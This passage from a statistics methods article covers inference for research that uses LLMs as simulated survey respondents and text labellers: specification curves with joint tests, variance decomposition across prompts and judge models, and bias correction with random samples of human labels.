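| How a model portrays two parties | Party labels among simulated people | All answers from a simulated person |

Shuffling works when any article could equally well have carried either newspaper's name if there were no effect. This fails if, for example, one newspaper covers more elections and the analysis adjusts for the topic, because shuffling the names also breaks the link between newspaper and topic. Simonsohn and colleagues use a bootstrap for such data, which resamples the rows instead of shuffling a column. specr's *Inference with specification curve analysis*, a guide to a free software package, explains the procedure. For each specification k, the researcher subtracts the estimated effect from the outcome:

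y*ₖ = yₖ − bₖx

Here x is the variable of interest and bₖ is its estimated effect, so the effect of x on the new outcome y*ₖ is exactly zero. The researcher then draws rows at random with replacement, refits every specification on those rows, and repeats this many times. Using the same rows for every specification preserves the overlap between them. *Tone in politics is not systematically related to macro trends* applied this test to observational data with 500 resamples.

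specr's version requires models that are linear in the outcome, which excludes the logistic regressions that researchers often use for yes-or-no labels. An early development version also refitted the models on too many rows and gave p-values that were too small, so even the test's software can affect the verdict.

Repeated requests to a model create another trap. Suppose a researcher simulates 100 people and asks each one the same question 50 times. The data set has 5,000 rows, but answers from the same simulated person resemble each other. If their correlation is 0.8, the rows contain about as much information about differences between the simulated people as

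5,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.8) ≈ 124

independent answers. Shuffling party labels row by row would treat them as 5,000 and make the p-value far too small.

Simulating more people would fix this, but it would add no real people to the sample. More requests give a more precise estimate of what the model answers. If the model exaggerates the difference between Democrats and Republicans by 30 points, a million requests will give a very precise estimate that is still 30 points too large.

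### Anchoring in 2,430 specifications

Vaccaro's simulation of anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull estimates towards it, shows how many specifications a curve for LLMs can include. It combined nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families with three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 specifications.

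The outcome was an anchoring index, which is 0 if the anchor has no effect and positive if estimates move towards the anchor. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from negative values, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to values above 1.0. A researcher could have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or an effect in the opposite direction.

A researcher who had seen all nine models' results could also pick three that agreed and present them as a robustness check. Vaccaro calls this an "illusion of robustness".

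The width of the curve can reflect real differences as well as arbitrary choices. Some models may be more prone to anchoring than others, and a distant anchor may work differently from a close one. For a question about one model, a separate curve would be more informative. Vaccaro presents the simulation as an illustration, reports no joint test, and takes no position on whether LLMs show anchoring.

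A joint test would also have to account for the small number of questions. To generalise beyond the five, a researcher could reverse the high and low anchors for whole questions at a time. There are only 2⁵ = 32 ways to do this, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value would be 2/32 = .0625, even if all five questions showed anchoring in the same direction. Adding models, prompts or repeated requests would not lower this limit, but a sixth question would lower it to .031.

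### A robust result that is wrong about people

Crainic, Yee and Koh, in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, applied specification curves to simulated American voters. Their grid of 2,592 specifications varied the model, voter description, question framing, system prompt style, temperature and number of solved examples. They ran 600 specifications, covering six LLMs, on three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies (ANES), a survey of US voters.

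The difference between simulated Democrats and Republicans kept the same direction in 95%, 95% and 83% of specifications on the three questions (p < .0001 for each). On gun control, the framing of the question explained 16% of the variance and the choice of model explained 6.5%. On the other two questions, the choice of model mattered most.

Crainic and colleagues compared the 83% to 95% agreement with a threshold of about 49%, which they derived from permutations. A threshold this low suggests that the specifications varied almost independently in the permuted data. If each shuffle had applied to all specifications at once, as in the hurricane test, chance alone would probably have produced much higher agreement. The evidence may therefore be weaker than the p-values suggest, although few people would doubt that LLMs give different answers for Democrats and Republicans.

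On the questions that Crainic and colleagues considered well posed, the simulated gap between Democrats and Republicans was 1.71 to 2.17 times the gap among ANES respondents, and the confidence intervals excluded a ratio of 1. If 70% of real Democrats and 30% of real Republicans supported a measure, a simulation with this error would show a gap of 68 to 87 points instead of 40.

A joint test cannot detect this error, because its null hypothesis is that party makes no difference to the simulated answers. Rejecting that hypothesis shows only that the models respond to the party named in the prompt. To find out whether they respond as people do, researchers have to compare the gap between parties in the simulated answers with the gap in human answers.

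Other models exaggerate partisanship too. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real survey respondents. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance in the simulated answers as in the human ones. Answers on unrelated topics, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as in human samples. GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme on every measure. But it also answered all of each respondent's questions in one request, which may have made its answers more consistent, so the result doesn't show that more capable models exaggerate more.

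The same limit applies to LLM labels. All three models in the newspaper example might mistake newspaper A's irony for hostility. Shuffling the names removes the link between newspaper and irony, so the shuffled curves would lie close to zero and the observed curve would look highly significant.

### What the curve leaves open

The result of the joint test depends on which specifications the researcher lists. Without model Z, the newspaper example has eight specifications and a median difference of 9.0 points. If 15 of the 500 shuffles produce a median at least that far from zero, the p-value falls from .088 to .03. A researcher could defend either list, perhaps by pointing to model Z's accuracy, but should do so before seeing the curve. Simonsohn and colleagues acknowledge that experts will list different specifications and that nobody can think of every valid one.

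A significant joint test does not show which estimate is right. With p = .03, the researcher could reject the claim that the true difference is zero under all eight specifications, but the difference could still be zero under some of them. The test also gives no reason to prefer the estimate of 5.5 points to the estimate of 12.

The graph also becomes hard to read as the grid grows, because each added choice between two options doubles the number of specifications. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, consider it barely possible to match estimates to choices even in a plot of 144 specifications. They propose a decision tree that keeps only the most influential choices and shows how these combine. They also cite a review in which about a quarter of multiverse analyses interpreted the estimates with little regard for the specifications behind them.

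A curve that shows only point estimates can hide differences in precision. Two specifications that both give 7 points may look identical on the curve even if one rests on 400 readable labels and the other on 40. Saraceno and Calcagnì (2026), in *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis*, therefore represent each result as a probability distribution and measure the distances between these distributions.

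Researchers also disagree about whether to run a joint test at all. For a long time, specr's developers hesitated to include one because a few unjustified specifications can outweigh the reasonable ones. They added one after frequent requests, but still warn about misuse.

### Testing single specifications

A researcher may want to know whether a particular specification shows an effect after allowing for the other 11. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the p-value by the number of tests. For the highest estimate in the newspaper example, this gives 12 × .012 = .14. The correction is too severe when the tests overlap, as these do.

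*Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* uses shuffling to account for the overlap. In each shuffle, the researcher records the smallest p-value among the specifications. The corrected p-value is the share of shuffles in which this minimum is no larger than the observed one. If the observed minimum is .012 and 35 of the 500 shuffles contain a p-value that small or smaller, the corrected value is .07, half the Bonferroni-corrected value. The paper applies the method to 48 ways of analysing whether blood oxygen around the time of brain surgery affects later complications.

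The paper claims only weak error control, which limits the chance of a false positive to 5% if no specification has a real effect. Suppose the labels from models X and Y reflect a real difference between the newspapers, but the true difference in model Z's labels is zero. Weak control then doesn't limit the chance of a false claim about model Z. Strong control keeps the chance of any false claim below 5%, whichever specifications have real effects.

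*Post-selection Inference in Multiverse Analysis (PIMA)* (Girardi, Vesely and colleagues, 2024) provides strong control for a broad class of regressions, including logistic ones. The test calculates how far each observation pushes the estimated effect up or down, then randomly flips the signs of these contributions. If there is no effect, the upward and downward contributions should roughly balance, so the random flips show how large an imbalance chance can create. The test applies the same flips to every specification, which preserves the overlap between them. The researcher gets a corrected p-value for each specification and can choose which to report after seeing the results.

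That method assumes independent observations, so it can't be used when each simulated person gives 50 answers. *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)* (Vesely and Andreella, 2026) extends it to grouped data. The extended method first summarises each group, such as all answers from one simulated person, and then flips the signs of whole groups. It gives a corrected p-value for each specification, an overall test, and a minimum number of specifications with a real effect. It needs enough answers per group for a stable summary.

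Correcting the p-value doesn't change the estimated difference. A researcher who reports the 12-point difference because it is the largest will therefore probably still overstate the true difference.

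## Averaging over configurations and correcting with human labels

A specification curve shows how widely the estimates differ but doesn't correct the errors in them. Averaging over several prompts and judges reduces these errors by canceling mistakes that differ between them, and a random sample of human labels lets researchers estimate the remaining bias and subtract it.

### Splitting the variance of an average

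Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, deals with scores that depend on more than the thing being measured. A pupil's essay mark, for example, also depends on the essay question and the examiner. The theory treats the question and the examiner as samples from the many that a school could have used, and estimates how much each contributes to the variation in marks. A "decision study" then uses these estimates to predict how precise the average mark would be with more questions or examiners. Messing adapts the theory to LLM pipelines, where prompts and judge models similarly add variation.

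Suppose LLM judges rate the hostility of newspaper articles from 0 to 100. A researcher averages the ratings of N articles, using V prompts, M judges and R repeats of each request. In slightly simplified form, the variance of the average is

σ²(a)/N + σ²(p)/V + σ²(j)/M + σ²(ap)/(NV) + σ²(aj)/(NM) + σ²(pj)/(VM) + σ²(r)/(NVMR)

The letters stand for articles, prompts, judges and repeats. The variance σ²(j) is large if some judges are stricter than others on every article. The interaction σ²(aj) is large if the judges disagree about particular articles, perhaps because only one of them detects irony.

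The table applies the formula to invented values for 100 articles, with one repeat.

| Source of variance | Single rating | Average with 1 prompt and 1 judge | Average with 3 prompts and 3 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Prompts | 4 | 4.00 | 1.33 |
| Judges | 9 | 9.00 | 3.00 |
| Article × prompt | 20 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Article × judge | 150 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Prompt × judge | 3 | 3.00 | 0.33 |
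| Repeats | 60 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| **Total** | **346** | **19.30** | **6.30** |
| **Standard error** | | **4.4 points** | **2.5 points** |

Disagreement about particular articles makes up 43% of the variance of a single rating, but only 8% of the variance of the average over 100 articles with one judge, because it largely cancels out across articles. The share due to a judge's general strictness rises from less than 3% for a single rating to 47% for the average.

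A researcher with one prompt and one judge would normally calculate the standard error from the spread between articles. In this example, that gives 1.8 points, but the true standard error is 4.4. Doubling the number of articles would lower it only to 4.2 points, while using three judges would lower it to 3.1.

### Where the variance came from in real pipelines

Messing had three LLM judges decide whether 141 model responses from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, were safe. About 44% of the variance of a single verdict came from judges disagreeing about particular responses, and about 4% came from prompt wording changing the verdict on particular responses. For the average safety score, overall differences between judges were the largest source of variance, at 43.8%, and the share from disagreement about particular responses fell to 16.7%. The general effect of prompt wording accounted for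 less than 0.5%.

Messing then projected the standard error for 360 possible designs. Compared with one prompt and one judge, three prompts and three judges would lower it by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design, with five prompts, three judges and eight repeats, would lower it by only another 5% at 120 times the cost. More prompts and repeats cannot reduce the variance due to having only 141 responses and three judges. Without a larger budget, using fewer responses and more judges would lower the standard error by 9%.

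The disagreement persisted with better judges. On 24 of the safety items, disagreement about particular items made up 24% of the variance with the original judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 61% with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. These are shares of the total variance, so the increase doesn't show that the newer judges made more mistakes. But an evaluator can't assume that frontier models will agree on what is safe.

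To measure the effect of ignoring these sources of variance, Messing took 45 configurations for each of three tasks and calculated an ordinary 95% confidence interval from each configuration. The table shows how often these intervals contained the average over all the configurations.

| Task | Ordinary interval | Interval including pipeline variance |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 93% | 93% |
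| Safety verdicts | 80% | 93% |
| Ratings of political ideology | 49% | 93% |

The ordinary intervals worked for MMLU, which is scored against an answer key, and were worst for ideology ratings, which depend most on judgement. To compute the wider intervals, a researcher first has to estimate the variance components in a pilot that varies the prompts and judges. A pilot costing about $16 identified the same main sources of variance as the full $75 run, but it underestimated the variance of one of the two designs by about a quarter. The pilot used part of the full run's data, so a pilot on new data might match the full run less closely.

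These intervals concern agreement with the average configuration, which may itself be wrong. Messing also compared LLM classifications of 50 responses about state institutions with the majority view of nine human raters. A single configuration agreed with the raters 76.3% of the time on average, and combining judges and temperatures raised this to 80.2%. The combined pipeline beat 73% of randomly chosen single configurations, so a single configuration could still have agreed with the raters more often.

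Disagreement among the configurations also showed which responses needed human attention. The LLM labels always matched the human majority on the third of responses where they varied least, but only 54.6% of the time on the third where they varied most. Each group had only about 17 responses, but choosing contested items for human review takes little extra work because the researcher already has the LLM labels.

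### When averaging gives the wrong answer

Averaging assumes that the prompts measure the same thing. In Messing's MMLU test, four prompts gave average accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. Messing excluded a fifth, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so the token limit cut off many responses. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share of the variance due to the prompt from 2.7% to 70%, and including them in an average would have mixed formatting failures into a measure of the model's knowledge. The same problem arises if one prompt measures hostility to a policy and another measures hostility to the minister.

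Judges can also differ too much for their average to be meaningful. When Messing asked three judges to choose between pairs of responses in a test of political ideology, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose response A in 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the configuration. GPT-4o chose it in 22% to 34%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 55% to 71%. The average of 34% did not reflect a consensus. The judges strongly preferred whichever response came second, and the remedy is to fix the scoring method before averaging.

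The opposite problem is harder to notice. If all the judges mistake newspaper A's irony for hostility, they will agree with each other and the average will keep the whole error. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how often judges make the same mistakes. The errors of its nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. In about half of these shared mistakes, the judges wrongly chose "contradiction", which was the correct label for only 16.5% of the items. Some reference labels may have been wrong too, but such a consistent pattern suggests a common bias. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent ones.

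Choosing judges from different companies gives limited protection against shared errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate these errors. To find a bias that all the judges share, researchers need information from outside the panel.

### Correcting an estimate with a random sample

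That information usually comes from people. Researchers have the LLM label every text and have people label a random subsample, then calculate

corrected estimate = mean LLM label (all texts) + mean of (human label − LLM label) (subsample)

Suppose an LLM labels 38% of 10,000 newspaper articles as hostile. People read 200 randomly chosen articles and label 62 of them (31%) as hostile, whereas the LLM labels 80 of the same 200 (40%). It gives 22 false alarms and misses 4 hostile articles. The average human-minus-LLM difference is −9 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 38 − 9 = 29%.

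The corrected estimate differs from the 31% in the human sample because, by chance, the LLM labeled a slightly larger share of articles hostile in the sample than in the archive. The correction uses the LLM labels to adjust for this difference, which also makes the estimate more precise. Its 95% confidence interval extends about 5 points on either side, compared with 6.4 points for the 200 human labels alone. The uncorrected LLM estimate has an interval of only ±1 point, but that interval is centered on the wrong value.

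Matching the corrected estimate's precision without the LLM would take about 340 human labels. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) calls this number the effective sample size and uses it to measure how much human work the LLM saves.

To compare two newspapers, the researcher applies the correction to each separately. Suppose the LLM labels 45% of newspaper A's articles and 35% of newspaper B's as hostile. If the human labels show that it overstates hostility by 10 points in A, because of irony, and by zero in B, both corrected shares are 35%, and the correction has removed a false difference that averaging over prompts would have left in place.

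The subsample has to be random, or at least drawn with known probabilities. If people checked only the articles that the LLM had labelled hostile, they would find the 22 false alarms but none of the 4 misses. The human samples in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) had an unrepresentative mix of people, and the correction gave larger errors on average than the human data alone. By contrast, the simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) included judges that favoured one of the two groups being compared, and the corrected tests kept false positives near 5%.

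### Three versions of the correction

Prediction-powered inference, in its later form, adds a weight λ to the LLM labels. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the estimate becomes

λ × mean LLM label + mean of (human label − λ × LLM label)

Setting λ = 1 gives essentially the formula above, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. The estimate is unbiased for any weight λ fixed in advance, even if the LLM is biased, and with a well-chosen weight it is never less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone.

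How much the LLM helps depends on the correlation r between its labels and the human ones. With the best weight and a very large number of LLM labels, the variance is 1 − r² times the variance from human labels alone. In the newspaper example r is 0.73, so the 200 human labels could be worth about 430. With a correlation of 0.3, they would be worth only 220. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found a similarly marginal gain on a data set where LLM and human preferences were weakly correlated.

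Design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), corrects each text instead of the average, so that researchers can put the corrected labels into a regression. In its simplest form, the corrected label is

LLM label + (human label − LLM label) / π

where π is the text's probability of being in the human sample. Texts outside the sample keep their LLM label. In the newspaper example, π is 200/10,000 = 0.02. If the LLM labelled an article hostile (1) and a person did not (0), its corrected label is 1 − 1/0.02 = −49. This number makes no sense for a single article, but it stands in for the false alarms among the 50 articles that this one represents. The average of all 10,000 corrected labels is again 29%. The full method replaces the raw LLM label with a prediction based on the LLM label and other information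 about the text. On 18 classification tasks, it had low bias and its confidence intervals were about as reliable as they should be.

Confidence-driven inference, by Gligorić and colleagues, directs more human labeling to texts where the LLM is likely to be wrong. The LLM outputs a confidence level for each label, and a second model, trained on the human labels collected so far, predicts where the LLM is wrong. Texts with a higher predicted error get a higher probability of human review. Dividing each correction by that probability keeps the estimate unbiased, so a correction counts ten times if the text had a 10% chance of review and a hundred times if it had a 1% chance. The method also chooses a weight for the LLM labels, as in prediction-powered inference.

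### The test of 21 techniques

Baumann and colleagues tested these ideas on their labelling tasks. They chose texts for human labelling at random, by the LLM's low confidence, or by predicted error. They then used only the human labels, mixed them with LLM labels for the remaining texts, or applied a statistical correction. For the mixtures and corrections, they picked an LLM at random, always used GPT-4o, or used whichever model did best on the human labels. This gives 3 techniques that use only human labels and 18 that also use LLM labels.

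Tests that used only 100 randomly chosen human labels gave false positives for about 10% of the hypotheses with no effect. The uncorrected mixtures of human and LLM labels gave 30% to 38%. A hundred human labels among thousands of LLM labels hardly change the average, so the LLM's bias remains. Confidence-driven inference brought false positives down to about 5% with as few as 100 human labels, and design-based supervised learning also reduced them substantially.

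But the corrections missed real effects much more often than the mixtures did, by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels and no LLM, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20%, lower on average than with any technique that used an LLM. The method of choosing texts made little difference. Choosing the model that did best on the human sample lowered the risk by about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o.

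### Why the corrections miss real effects

The correction depends on the average human-minus-LLM difference, which the researcher can estimate only from the human sample. Even thousands of extra LLM labels don't make this estimate more precise. An uncorrected mixture of human and LLM labels looks precise because the analysis treats every LLM label as correct and therefore reports small false differences as well as small real ones.

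Suppose 40% of newspaper A's articles and 30% of newspaper B's are truly hostile, and the researcher has 5,000 articles from each. The LLM is as accurate as in the earlier example, and its error rates are the same for both newspapers. The table shows how often a test at the 5% level would detect the difference.

| Method | 100 human labels | 1,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 18% | 92% |
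| Correction with the best weight | 34% | More than 99% |
| Uncorrected mixture | Nearly always | Nearly always |

With 100 human labels, the corrected test misses the difference about two thirds of the time, while the mixture almost never misses it. But the mixture would give an equally confident result if the LLM's errors had created the difference. The corrected test therefore misses more effects mostly because its standard error reflects the actual uncertainty.

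In this example, the correction still does better than human labels alone, but Baumann and colleagues found that it did worse on average. Part of the reason may be that the example assumes the best weight, but researchers have to estimate it from the same small human sample. Dividing by small probabilities also makes the estimates unstable, because a few disagreements can count for thousands of texts.

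The test also limited how much LLM labels could help. The data sets had at most about 10,000 texts, and the human sample could cover up to 70% of a data set. If people have already labelled 1,000 of 1,500 texts, LLM labels for the other 500 can't add much. A researcher with a million texts has more to gain, provided the LLM's labels correlate well with the human ones.

*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion on four data sets. On average, both design-based supervised learning and prediction-powered inference gave regression estimates closer to those from the full expert labels than a small expert sample did. Design-based supervised learning did better overall but less consistently. The study measured how close the estimates were, not whether they agreed on significance at the .05 level, so an estimate could move closer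 to the full-label result and still count as a missed effect for Baumann and colleagues.

Baumann and colleagues suggest using an uncorrected mixture when missed effects are the greater concern, as in a replication. This is hard to recommend when about a third of true null hypotheses would come out significant. If the budget for human labels is too small for a corrected test to detect a plausible effect, a wide interval is still more informative than a narrow, biased one.

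### The human sample has its own limits

A random sample may contain very few of the errors that matter. In *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), an LLM checks job postings for a feature that 13% of them have, and misses 55% of those cases. Removing the misses eliminated the entire bias, while removing the false alarms eliminated none of it. But a random sample of 250 postings would contain only about 18 misses, and the precision of the corrected result depends on them.

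The feature was also an explanatory variable in the regression, and some software can correct only outcomes. According to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), the Python package ppi_py has this limitation, while the R package dsl can correct both outcomes and explanatory variables.

Human labels can also be wrong, and the standard correction then carries their bias into the estimate. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, propose a second correction. Two people label every text in the sample, and an expert reviews a random subset, with texts the two disagree on more likely to be chosen. The expert labels correct the human labels, which then correct the LLM's. In tests, this reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the expert-reviewed texts, as long as the ordinary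 human labels were informative. The result still depends on how the expert defines hostility.

The correction also leaves researchers some freedom. A researcher who checks the p-value after every 50 human labels and stops once it falls below .05 will get too many false positives, just as the simulated researchers who kept adding participants did. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) addresses this with intervals that remain valid whenever the researcher stops. A researcher could also correct the labels from ten prompts and report only the most favourable result, which would be biased even though each corrected estimate is unbiased on its own. Preregistering the prompts and the size of the human sample prevents both problems.

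Averaging and correction work well together. Messing notes that averaging labels across several prompts reduces the random part of the LLM's error, which leaves less noise to correct with the human sample. The human labels can then correct the bias that the prompts share. Since LLM labels cost far less than human ones, averaging over a few prompts or models is often the cheaper way to get a more precise estimate from a fixed number of human labels.
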